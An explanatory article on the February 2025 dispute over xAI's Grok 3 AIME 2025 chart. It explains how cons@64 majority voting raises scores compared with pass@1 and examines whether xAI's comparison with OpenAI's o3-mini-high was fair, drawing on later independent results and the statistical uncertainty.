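# The dispute over cons@64 scores in xAI's Grok 3 chart for AIME 2025

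## What is cons@64, and why does it raise a model's score?

In February 2025, the AI company xAI published a bar chart in which its new Grok 3 reasoning models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam. The top part of Grok 3's bars came from cons@64, which scores only a model's most frequent answer after it has answered each problem 64 times. The bar for o3-mini-high showed single answers only. OpenAI staff called this deceptive, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's own method.

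The models in xAI's chart are reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they give an answer. OpenAI made this type of model widely known in September 2024 with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model's accuracy rose with more training and with more test-time compute, meaning the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A developer can increase test-time compute by letting the model think for longer before it gives one answer, which is roughly what the "high" in o3-mini-high stands for, or by asking the model the same question many times, as in cons@64.

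### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) holds the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for high-school students who did very well in its earlier contests. Each paper has 15 problems and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA offers two papers a year so that students who cannot make the main date have an alternate. *2024-25 AIME Thresholds Are Available* (MAA, 2025) gives the 2025 dates as 6 and 12 February. AI companies use "AIME 2025" to mean both papers together, 30 problems in all.

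The format is convenient for testing language models because a program can check a whole number against the key without judging a proof, and a blind guess has only one chance in a thousand of being right. But this exam was attractive in February 2025 mainly because it was new. Older exams and their solutions are widely available on the internet, and developers train language models on text from there, so a good score on an old exam may partly reflect memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

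Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tried to measure it. They compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results at the same percentile to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. So xAI had a good reason to prefer the new papers. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February, stressed that the exam had appeared "just 7 days ago", which was true of the second paper, though the first was 13 days old.

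Although AIME 2025 was a new exam, Balunovic and colleagues found eight of its problems already online in similar form. These were mostly easy problems and did not change the overall results. The exam has since become too easy to separate the best models. In their tests, OpenAI's later GPT-5 averaged 95.0% with single answers.

### Three ways to score repeated answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the score from a single run depends a good deal on luck. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that one mid-sized DeepSeek model scored 43.3% on one run and 70.0% on another, with an average of 56.6% over 64 runs.

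The usual remedy is to average over several answers, which gives pass@1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, defines pass@1 using k answers to each problem, typically between 4 and 64. Each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of those marks is the model's score on the problem, and the average over all problems is its pass@1. The "1" means one attempt, because the score estimates how often a person who asks once will get a right answer, even if the tester collected 64 answers.

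For cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", the tester also collects 64 answers to each problem but grades only the most common one, so each problem scores either 1 or 0. People also call this a majority vote, though the winning answer doesn't need a majority. If 20 of the 64 answers are 113 and no other number appears more than five times, the model's answer is 113.

Pass@64 sounds similar to both of these metrics but is far more generous. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right. To get a correct answer from those 64, someone still has to identify the right one, and the score leaves out the difficulty of that step. The vote in cons@64 selects one answer without using the answer key, so a user could run it on a problem that nobody has solved.

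People often confuse consensus scores with pass@ scores, and even specialists do it. In a correction to *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an Interconnects newsletter essay, the writer admits having used "pass@" loosely for a majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) shows the gap between the two measures, using 16 responses per problem from each of three openly available models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. In 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, the right answer was present but outvoted.

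### Why the vote helps

Majority voting in language models goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The Google researchers reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different answers, so sound attempts should agree more often than faulty ones. They had each model write 40 solutions per question, discarded the working and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Google's PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. (The lower figure comes from a single answer in which the model always took its most likely next word, so it is close to a pass@1 score but not the same.) The method needs no further training and no second model to judge the answers. It works by counting matching answers, so it needs questions with a fixed answer, and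 AIME suits it very well because its answers are whole numbers.

Voting cannot raise a model's score on a task the model is unable to do. In the same experiments, the weakest model scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four words, both with a single answer and with the vote.

A model gets a problem right under cons@64 when the right answer is its most frequent one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of answers grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one, and to 0 if it is less likely. The right answer doesn't need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, but whose right answer still wins the vote because its wrong answers are spread over many values. With 64 answers, that would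 mean about 19 votes for the right answer and perhaps three or four for each wrong one.

How sure is the result at 64? *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a guarantee. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the model's most frequent answer and that of the runner-up, K the number of answers and A the number of different answers the model might give. The vote then returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

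1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and each of ten wrong answers 5% of the time. The gap is 0.45, and with 64 answers the formula guarantees at least a 98.5% chance that the consensus answer is right. The actual chance is much closer to 100% because the bound is cautious. With only 16 answers, the formula provides no guarantee.

A made-up exam of 30 problems shows how this affects a total score. The model is right 95% of the time on 20 easy problems. On 8 medium problems, it is right 50% of the time, and its wrong answers vary. On the last 2, which are trap problems, it is right 10% of the time, but 60% of the time a tempting mistake leads it to the same wrong answer.

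| Invented problems | Chance that one answer is right | Expected marks, pass@1 | Marks, cons@64 | Marks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 95% | 19.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 middling | 50% | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 traps | 10% | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| All 30 | | 23.2 (77.3%) | 28 (93.3%) | 30 (100%) |

The two right-hand columns show what happens almost every time. The same model scores 77.3%, 93.3% or 100% depending on how the tester counts. The vote adds a net 4.8 marks to pass@1. It gains four on the middling problems, where a single attempt is right half the time but the vote is almost always right, and one on the easy problems. It loses a little on the traps, because it discards the occasional lucky correct answer.

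The example's scores, 77.3 and 93.3, were chosen to match the two scores for Grok 3 in Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025). Many other mixtures of problems would give the same pair, so the match doesn't prove how Grok 3's answers were actually distributed. But the example shows that a score can rise 16 points without trickery or extra knowledge in the model.

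Traps can also outweigh the gains on other questions. Accuracy can therefore fall as more answers are added, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says it only ever improves. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where wrong answers cannot scatter and the threshold really is 50%. As votes are added, questions above that threshold move towards certain success and questions below it towards certain failure, so the overall score depends on the mix. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a model scores exactly 75% with one answer. Under voting, the score stays flat on one set, drops quickly on another, and rises before falling on a third. Voting is less risky on AIME because wrong answers can scatter across 999 values.

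### Gains that developers measured

OpenAI reported both pass@1 and cons@64 scores in an appendix to its o1 announcement, and its charts showed cons@64 as a shaded extension above a solid pass@1 bar. In January 2025, DeepSeek made the same comparison for several models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had learned to reason purely by trial and reward, and a small 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger one. The table lists some of these figures. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

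| Model | Test | pass@1 | cons@64 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | +4.1 |
| o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 56.7 | +12.1 |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 83.3 | +8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 86.7 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 83.3 | +27.8 |
| o1 | GPQA Diamond, all | 77.3 | 78.0 | +0.7 |
| o1 | GPQA Diamond, biology | 69.2 | 68.4 | −0.8 |

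The gains on AIME are large and very uneven. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, rarely found the right answer, so there were few correct answers for a vote to select. On the biology questions, o1 scored slightly lower with 64 answers than with one. This is probably partly because the questions are multiple choice, which leaves only a few options for errors to spread over. But the format cannot fully explain the result, because o1-preview gained 7.8 points from voting on the same questions.

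The rows for o1 and the two DeepSeek models are the relevant ones for the Grok 3 dispute. On pass@1, o1 led DeepSeek-R1-Zero by 74.4 to 71.0, but on cons@64 it trailed by 83.3 to 86.7. So even a fair comparison can favor either model, depending on the measure. Comparing one model's cons@64 score with another's pass@1 score can be much more misleading. By that comparison, DeepSeek's 7B model seems to beat o1 by almost nine points, although it was 19 points behind on pass@1 and level on cons@64.

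Voting has a similar effect on AIME 2025 itself. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 53.9% with single answers and 67.0% with a vote among 64 answers.

### What 64 answers cost

Generating 64 answers takes about 64 times the computation of generating one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counted tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure and charge for a model's output. A small model on GSM8K used 297 tokens per question for one answer and 4,749 for sixteen, almost exactly sixteen times as many, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 80.9%. A larger model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 90.1% to 93.4% with the same proportional increase in tokens.

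Voting costs more with reasoning models because their answers are so long. Interconnects calculated that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had written about 55,000 tokens per answer on a set of visual puzzles. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI then charged for o1, one answer of that length would cost $3.30 and a vote among 64 would cost $211. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user need not wait 64 times as long, but each one still adds to the cost. Interconnects expected most users to get between a single answer and a vote among ten, depending on their subscription.

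## What did xAI's chart show, and was it OpenAI's own method?

xAI presented Grok 3 on Monday, 17 February 2025, in a livestream on X, Elon Musk's social network. TechTarget's *XAI's Grok-3 highlights openness and transparency concerns* names the presenters as Musk, the xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba and Yuhuai Wu, and Igor Babuschkin, who defended the chart three days later. By the next day, as Wccftech (2025) reported, xAI was calling Grok 3 the "world's smartest AI" on X.

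### The bars

One chart in the livestream compared six reasoning models on AIME 2025. Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk unveils Grok-3 and Grok-3 mini that outperform other AI chatbots* (2025) lists them as Grok 3 Reasoning Beta and its mini version, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and older o1, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking. xAI's blog post calls Grok 3 Reasoning Beta "Grok 3 (Think)". The dispute was about the two Grok models and o3-mini-high. The table gives their scores as reported by Data Phoenix, and its last column converts them into problems solved.

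| Model | Solid bar (pass@1) | Top of shaded bar (cons@64) | Problems out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3 | 93.3 | 23.2, or 28.0 with the vote |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82.0 | 90.8 | 24.6, or 27.2 with the vote |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | none | 26.0 |

Both Grok models scored higher than o3-mini-high at the tops of their bars, which show the result of a vote over 64 answers. The full model led by 6.7 points and the mini model by 4.2. Their single-answer scores, shown by the solid parts of the bars, were 9.3 and 4.6 points below o3-mini-high's, so the mini model was ahead of the full model without the vote.

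According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee pointed out on X that the chart's figure for o3-mini-high was the average of the model's MathArena scores on the two AIME 2025 exams. MathArena, an independent testing project by Balunovic and colleagues, used single answers. The chart therefore compared xAI's self-reported results with an outside group's measurement.

The 90.8% score can't come from a single round of cons@64. Voting gives one answer per problem, which is either right or wrong, so one round on 30 problems can score 90.0% (27 right) or 93.3% (28 right) but nothing in between. xAI must have averaged several rounds or given partial credit for ties, though its post doesn't explain the figure. Four rounds would fit, because 109 right out of 120 is 90.8%. Averaging isn't suspicious, and OpenAI's 13.4% for GPT-4o on AIME 2024 isn't a whole number of problems either.

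### What xAI told readers about the shading

People who saw the chart in the first two days struggled to tell what the light area meant. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published the day after the livestream, asked what the shaded regions showed and noted that without exact details nobody could know how much computation each model had used. Weights & Biases' *xAI Unveils Grok-3*, from the same day, reported that the team had improved the model's performance by letting it "think longer", which describes a longer chain of thought well but not a vote among 64 separate answers. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions only a "large but unspecified amount of computation".

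xAI did name the method in its blog post of 19 February. There xAI wrote that Grok 3 (Think) had reached 93.3% with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". So the company did not conceal the vote, and this disclosure came the day before OpenAI's Boris Power accused it of cheating. The wording was still hard on a lay reader. The post did not explain the term, and the sentence left out the 77.3% that the same model scored with single answers.

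The post also doesn't say whether the other scores were cons@64. Right after the 93.3%, xAI wrote that the model "also attained" 84.6% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The GPQA score probably did use some extra computation, because *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives 85% as Grok 3's score at the high-computation setting. If the programming score was also a consensus score, xAI would have needed a way to decide when two programs count as the same answer.

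xAI did not connect the 93.3% score to any feature customers could use. Its post told users to press a "Think" button, and the livestream also introduced a "Big Brain" mode that used more computation, but xAI did not say that either ran a vote. Someone who pressed Think once and got one answer should have expected a score closer to 77.3%.

Developers usually give such details in a technical report or a model card, which describes how they tested a model and what its limits are. xAI published neither with Grok 3, and said that both reasoning models were still in training. OpenAI (2025) had released a system card, its name for a similar document, with o3-mini. Outsiders also could not easily test Grok 3 themselves. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that the API, which lets other people's programs send questions to the model, would open only "in the coming weeks".

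### The argument on X

The user @nrehiew_ raised the problem on 18 February, in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces along with the later ones. If the light blue part showed "best of N scores", the user wrote, then Grok 3 was really at about o1's level, and xAI was about nine months behind OpenAI. The user was guessing at what the shading meant, and the guess was slightly off. "Best of N" usually means that a scoring method picks one of the answers, while cons@64 counts matching answers. But the user was right to imply that Grok 3 should be judged by the solid bar. The nine-month figure is harder to understand, because OpenAI had announced o1 only five months earlier.

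Other early critics complained that xAI's livestream charts left out OpenAI's full o3 model, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but had not released. Interconnects noted that o3's announced scores were clearly higher than those in xAI's reasoning charts, and one X user posted a version of a chart with o3's numbers added. This complaint seems weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could use o3.

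A comparison of models that people can use may reasonably leave it out. But xAI did not strictly follow that rule. Interconnects believed that Grok 3 mini, which was in the charts, had been announced but not released, although Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* reported that the Think button ran the mini model. The slogan "world's smartest AI" also had no exception for unreleased rivals.

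The choice of tests also drew criticism. Wccftech reported that many people were asking for Grok 3's scores on the very hard benchmarks FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and HLE. Interconnects counted four evaluations, compared with 10 to 20 at the release of models such as DeepSeek-R1, and thought it very likely that Grok 3 did not beat its peers in every category.

Staff at the two companies joined the argument on 20 February. Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, said he was disappointed that xAI's staff had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" that xAI had no need to oversell, but said o3-mini was better in every evaluation, a claim that went well beyond AIME. Babuschkin replied the same day: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." He attached an image that LatestLY describes as showing AIME 2024 results.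 The user Teortaxes, whose own chart was by then part of the dispute, wrote that OpenAI's use of test-time compute deserved more scrutiny too.

LatestLY also relays a TechCrunch story that an OpenAI employee objected to xAI leaving out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64. This objection was more specific than Power's. It holds if xAI gave one side of the comparison 64 answers and the other side one, even if nobody lied. Babuschkin's posted reply appealed to precedent and did not address whether the comparison was fair.

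### Was it the same method?

If "method" means the metric, Babuschkin was right. xAI used the same label, cons@64, and the same number of answers as OpenAI did for o1 in September 2024.

He was also mostly right about the drawing. The light blue extensions in xAI's chart meant the same thing as the shaded ones in OpenAI's o1 charts. But OpenAI explained the solid and shaded parts under its chart, and again in the text beside its o3-mini chart in January, while readers of xAI's livestream chart were still guessing what the extensions meant a day later. According to the forum post *o3*, OpenAI also didn't say what the light blue bar meant when it announced a 25% score for o3 on FrontierMath in December 2024, so that chart is a closer precedent for xAI's than the two OpenAI explained.

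The defense fails because OpenAI presented its comparison differently. The o1 announcement compared OpenAI's own models and gave both the single-answer and majority-vote AIME scores for each, so readers could compare the models on the same measure. o1 came first on both. On GPQA Diamond, o1 led o1-preview by 77.3 to 73.3 with single answers but trailed it by 78.0 to 78.3 with majority voting. OpenAI published all four scores, so readers could see that the order changed.

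In its o3-mini chart of 31 January, OpenAI does seem to have scored some models by majority vote over 64 answers and others on a single answer. Data Phoenix argues that this chart made an entirely different point from xAI's. OpenAI used it to show that o3-mini-high, with one answer per problem, beat o1 even when o1 had 64. xAI used the 64-answer vote for its own new models but not for a competitor's.

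OpenAI's page indirectly supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that o3-mini at high effort outperformed o1-mini and o1, and that the "gray shaded regions" showed the vote. In the image's text description, the older models are gray and the newer ones yellow. If that description is accurate, the gray shading belonged to the older models, as Data Phoenix says.

The same description puts o3-mini-high at 83.6%, while other accounts of its AIME 2024 score give 87.3%. In September, OpenAI had reported 83.3% for o1 with the vote. If the January chart used that score again, o3-mini-high led o1 by either 4.0 points or only 0.3, which is far less than one problem. The descriptions on the page are not very reliable (the one for the FrontierMath results mentions only a black grid with thin white lines), so 83.6% may be a mistake. With either figure, o3-mini-high is ahead and the chart supports OpenAI's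 claim.

Without the shaded parts, o3-mini-high, the model OpenAI was advertising, still leads o1 in OpenAI's January chart, and by a wider margin, because the shading raised only o1's score. In xAI's chart, removing the shaded parts puts both Grok models below o3-mini-high, so xAI's claim to lead on AIME 2025 depended on the shading.

In xAI's defense, its chart showed the single-answer scores as solid bars, so a reader who knew the convention could find the fair comparison. Their inclusion also suggests that xAI was not trying to hide them. According to LatestLY, TechCrunch noted that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts comparing its own models. But misleading charts from OpenAI would not make xAI's chart fair, because it still lacked a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high.

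### Could xAI have given o3-mini-high the vote?

xAI had no official score to copy. OpenAI released o3-mini six days before the first AIME 2025 paper, so its launch material could not include the exam, and MathArena's figure came from single answers. Neither LatestLY nor Data Phoenix gives a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, although an OpenAI employee complained about its absence. OpenAI could have ended that part of the argument by running the vote and publishing the result.

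xAI could probably have run it too. OpenAI opened o3-mini's API on 31 January to selected developers in its usage tiers 3 to 5, and they could set the reasoning effort to high. A full cons@64 run on both papers needs 30 × 64 = 1,920 answers. Even at $3.30 each, which is what a very long o3 answer would cost at o1's prices, the total is about $6,300, and o3-mini was the cheapest model in OpenAI's reasoning series. xAI was meanwhile in talks to raise as much as $10 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Wccftech cites.

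xAI had only five days between the second paper and the livestream. But the attempts can run in parallel, and xAI collected 64 answers per problem from two of its own models in those days. It is unclear whether xAI had an account in the right tier, or how quickly OpenAI would have let it send the questions. If access was the obstacle, xAI could still, at no expense, have ranked the models by their solid bars or written "single answers only" next to o3-mini-high.

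### What the press reported

Much of the coverage treated the taller bars as a fair comparison. Beebom wrote that Grok 3's reasoning model did much better than its competitors on AIME 2025, which is false for o3-mini-high when both models get one answer per problem. On 21 February, a day after Power and Babuschkin argued in public, Notebookcheck's *xAI launches Grok 3 AI with chart-topping performance* ranked the Grok 3 (Think) models generally best at mathematics without mentioning the 64-answer vote. *Grok 3 Scales Up* said that the winning scores used extra computation, but still listed them as wins over o3-mini at high effort.

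Skeptical reporters did not necessarily notice the shading either. Wccftech questioned xAI's claim to be best in class because of the missing benchmarks and some failed puzzles, and reported that prediction-market odds of Grok 3 being the most powerful AI had slipped from 91% to 78%. But it did not discuss how xAI had scored the benchmarks it published.

Two outlets covered the dispute itself. LatestLY printed posts from both sides and reached no verdict. It once misprinted the metric as "cons@24", which may reflect how unfamiliar the term was. Data Phoenix put the story under the heading "Misleading benchmarks", explained both metrics and concluded that Babuschkin's defense was not entirely accurate. It also reported an objection from people in the discussion that no comparison of scores is substantively fair unless it accounts for how much computation each model may use. That objection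 also applies to o3-mini-high's single answers, because the "high" setting uses more computation to improve accuracy.

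## Which model was ahead when both were scored the same way?

When every model got one answer per problem, o3-mini-high was ahead of both Grok 3 models on AIME 2025. Its lead over Grok 3 (Think), 86.6% to 77.3%, is probably too large to be luck. Its lead over Grok 3 mini (Think), which scored 82.0%, could easily be luck, and Grok 3 mini later did better on another competition from the same month. Nobody seems to know which model would lead after a vote among 64 answers, because o3-mini-high's score with that method is missing.

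### Single answers

Later results support the score for o3-mini-high. MathArena gave the model each problem four times, and 104 of its 120 answers were right, or 86.7%. OpenAI later published almost the same figure, 86.5%, in a chart for gpt-oss, its freely downloadable models. That part of the chart is headed "With Tools", which would make the comparison unfair, but o3-mini's name has an asterisk there. The asterisk probably means that o3-mini worked without tools, since it disappears in the science panel, which is headed "Without Tools". The chart's 87.3% for o3-mini on AIME 2024 also matches the figure other accounts give for the model at high effort.

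A third figure, again 86.5%, comes from the *AIME Benchmark* by Vals AI, a company that tests models. The company ran the 2024 and 2025 exams eight times each and published one average for all 60 problems, so the figure isn't a score for AIME 2025 alone. Vals AI found that models did much better on the 2024 problems, so the close match with MathArena may be partly a coincidence.

After xAI opened its API, Balunovic and colleagues tested Grok 3 mini at its high setting and got 81.7%, or 98 right answers out of 120. xAI had reported 82.0% for single answers. This is the best evidence that xAI reported the solid bars in its chart honestly. However, xAI was still training the model in February and may have changed it before outsiders could test it, and the later version's training data could also have included the exam.

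The same project tested both models on the February 2025 round of HMMT, a harder student competition that also has 30 problems. Grok 3 mini scored 74.2% and o3-mini-high scored 67.5%. Across both competitions, Grok 3 mini gave 187 right answers out of 240 and o3-mini-high gave 185.

The final results in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) are nearly as close. o3-mini scored 86.5% and Grok 3 mini 85.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 480. (Vals AI lists Grok 3 mini twice without naming the settings. The other entry has 70.6% and used about a third as many tokens, so it is presumably the low setting.)

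| Source of the scores | Problems | o3-mini-high | Grok 3 mini (Think) | Grok 3 (Think) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's chart, as given by Data Phoenix | AIME 2025 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Balunovic and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 81.7 | none |
| Balunovic and colleagues | HMMT, February 2025 | 67.5 | 74.2 | none |
| Vals AI | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 86.5 | 85.0 | none |
| OpenAI | AIME 2025 | 86.5 | none | none |

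The last column is nearly empty because Grok 3 (Think) had no API, so outsiders had no practical way to run it through a full benchmark. In *Go Grok Yourself*, written at the launch, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, as saying that full testing would have to wait for an API.

People could still test the model by hand. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about two hours giving it puzzles and placed it near o1-pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month model. He also asked for "actual, real evaluations". A subscriber could also have typed in the 30 AIME problems several times, within xAI's usage limits.

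MathArena reported one result for a model it calls simply "Grok 3", on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. This was probably the reasoning version, since MathArena's policy was to leave out models without reasoning. Grok 3 scored 2.0 points out of 42 and o3-mini scored 0.9, and Balunovic and colleagues regard the two as indistinguishable. Neither MathArena nor Vals AI lists Grok 3 (Think) on AIME 2025, so its 77.3% rests on xAI's own report. Vals AI lists plain Grok 3 at 58.8%, but that appears to be the model without extended reasoning.

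### How much of the gap could be luck?

Balunovic and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a score by treating each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. If p is the share of right answers and N the number of answers, then

variance = p(1 − p) / N.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far a score typically varies by chance. N is described as the number of questions, but the published margins are correct only if N counts every answer. For o3-mini-high, p is 0.867 and N is 120, so the standard error is 3.1 points. Roughly doubling that gives the published 95% margin of 6.1 points either way.

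For Grok 3 (Think), the result depends on how many times xAI ran the exam, which xAI didn't report in its post. The 77.3% score can't come from a single run, because one run of 30 problems can produce 76.7% (23 right) or 80.0% (24 right) but nothing in between. Two, three or four runs can't produce it either. The smallest number that can is five, with 116 right answers out of 150, assuming xAI rounded correctly.

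The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Grok 3's standard error with five runs is 3.4 points and the other model's is 3.1, so the gap's standard error is √(3.1² + 3.4²), or about 4.6 points. The gap of 9.3 points is therefore 2.0 standard errors.

| Runs behind Grok 3's 77.3% | Answers | Grok 3's standard error | Gap to o3-mini-high |
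|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible, for comparison) | 30 | 7.6 points | 1.1 standard errors |
| 5 | 150 | 3.4 points | 2.0 standard errors |
| 64 | 1,920 | 1.0 point | 2.9 standard errors |

If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 2.0 standard errors about one time in 20, and a gap of at least 2.9 less than one time in 200. The case in the last row seems the most likely, since xAI already had 64 answers per problem for the vote and had no reason to discard most of them. For Grok 3 mini, the 4.6-point gap is only 1.0 to 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that o3-mini-high was better.

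The formula is rough, and its estimate can be too high or too low. It treats all problems as equally hard, but a strong model gets many AIME problems right nearly every time, so its total varies less from run to run than the formula implies. In the invented exam used earlier to explain voting, where the model also averages 77.3%, the true standard error of one run is 5.9 points, while the formula gives 7.6.

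But that only describes repeated attempts at the same 30 problems. Judging which model is better at competition mathematics in general also means allowing for uncertainty from the choice of problems, which more runs don't reduce. In the invented exam, this adds about 5 points of uncertainty. Some of it cancels when two models take the same exam, so MathArena ranks models with a test that compares their answers problem by problem. xAI's post doesn't include the Grok 3 answers needed for such a test.

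The formula also leaves out differences in how the two companies, or a company and an outside tester, set up the exam. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details matter in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other sets of mathematics problems. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's chance choices.

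Single-answer scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on AIME 2024. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its wording, changed some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed one score by 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, and MathArena used four.

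These numbers probably overstate the problem for Grok 3 and o3-mini-high. They come from far weaker models, and when a model gets 30% or 50% of problems right, its score can vary more from run to run than when it gets 87%. Averaging several runs also reduces this variation. Balunovic and colleagues drew 25 four-run averages for each of several models on HMMT and found that each model's averages stayed close together. MathArena's result for Grok 3 mini was within half a point of xAI's, so the two setups can't have affected that model's score very differently, unless two differences happened to cancel out.

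### The missing vote

Neither xAI nor OpenAI appears to have published a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, and MathArena and Vals AI only averaged the scores of individual answers. Someone else may have calculated one, but no such score came up in the public argument.

The X user Teortaxes, an open fan of DeepSeek, posted his own chart during the dispute and concluded that Grok looked good in it. He jokingly called the chart "DeepSeek propaganda" because some readers had taken it as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on Grok. LatestLY reproduces his comment but doesn't list the scores or where he got them, so we can't tell from the chart which model was ahead.

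o3-mini-high averaged 26 problems out of 30 without voting. It would have needed to gain two problems from voting to match Grok 3's 93.3%, and an average of only 1.2 to match Grok 3 mini's 90.8%. Voting raised Grok 3 (Think)'s score by 4.8 problems and Grok 3 mini's by 2.6, and it raised o1's by 2.7 on AIME 2024, so a gain of two seems quite achievable.

Still, o3-mini-high could gain at most four problems from voting, and the result depends on how its mistakes were spread across problems. Sixteen of its 120 answers in MathArena's test were wrong. If it had failed the same four problems every time, the vote would probably have left it at 26. If it had got eight problems right half the time and its wrong answers had varied, the vote could have raised it to 30. MathArena publishes the models' raw responses, so anyone can check how the mistakes were spread, but four answers per problem are too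 few to predict a vote among 64 with much confidence.

If both models had been scored by cons@64, xAI's claim to first place might or might not have held up. They could also quite possibly have tied at 28 problems.

### Was o3-mini better "in every eval"?

Boris Power's claim that o3-mini beat Grok 3 in every evaluation was too strong. He was right about single-answer scores on AIME 2025. But xAI's charts also covered AIME 2024, the science test GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its "usual mode", without the extra computation, beat o3-mini-high on all three. Results on HMMT later contradicted his claim too.

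Power might answer that he meant the full model. That claim is harder to check, because the text of xAI's post gives no single-answer scores for Grok 3 (Think) on those three tests. On GPQA, Grok 3 scored 75.4% with reasoning off and 84.6% with reasoning on, though the higher score probably used a vote. *Grok 3 Scales Up* lists o3-mini-high at 80%, between those two scores, so the single-answer score for Grok 3 (Think) could have been higher or lower than o3-mini-high's. OpenAI's later chart gives o3-mini only 77.0% on GPQA Diamond, which would make Power's claim harder to defend.

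xAI also said that an early version of Grok 3 led every category in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. Power may not have counted a ranking based on people's preferences as an evaluation, but many companies advertise their Chatbot Arena results.

xAI itself ran the three benchmarks on which Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high, and one of them, AIME 2024, had been online for a year. Even so, these were single-answer comparisons of the kind OpenAI's staff were asking for.

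### What did each score cost?

Even when every model is scored on a single answer, some can use more computation than others. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had this in mind when he asked what the shading meant, because xAI had not disclosed how much computation the answers took. Teortaxes made the same complaint about OpenAI, putting the 1 in o3-mini-high's "pass@1" in mocking quotation marks and accusing the company of "chicanery" over the extra computation behind the high setting.

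His point is a good one, and MathArena's results show how much the effort setting matters. On AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 48.3% at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high. The longer chain of thought at high effort added 38 points, more than twice what Grok 3 (Think) gained from its vote. Raising the effort was also much cheaper than taking a vote. Balunovic and colleagues paid an average of $0.34 to run o3-mini through a competition once at low effort and $1.92 at high effort, which is less than six times as much. A 64-answer vote costs about 64 times as much as a single answer.

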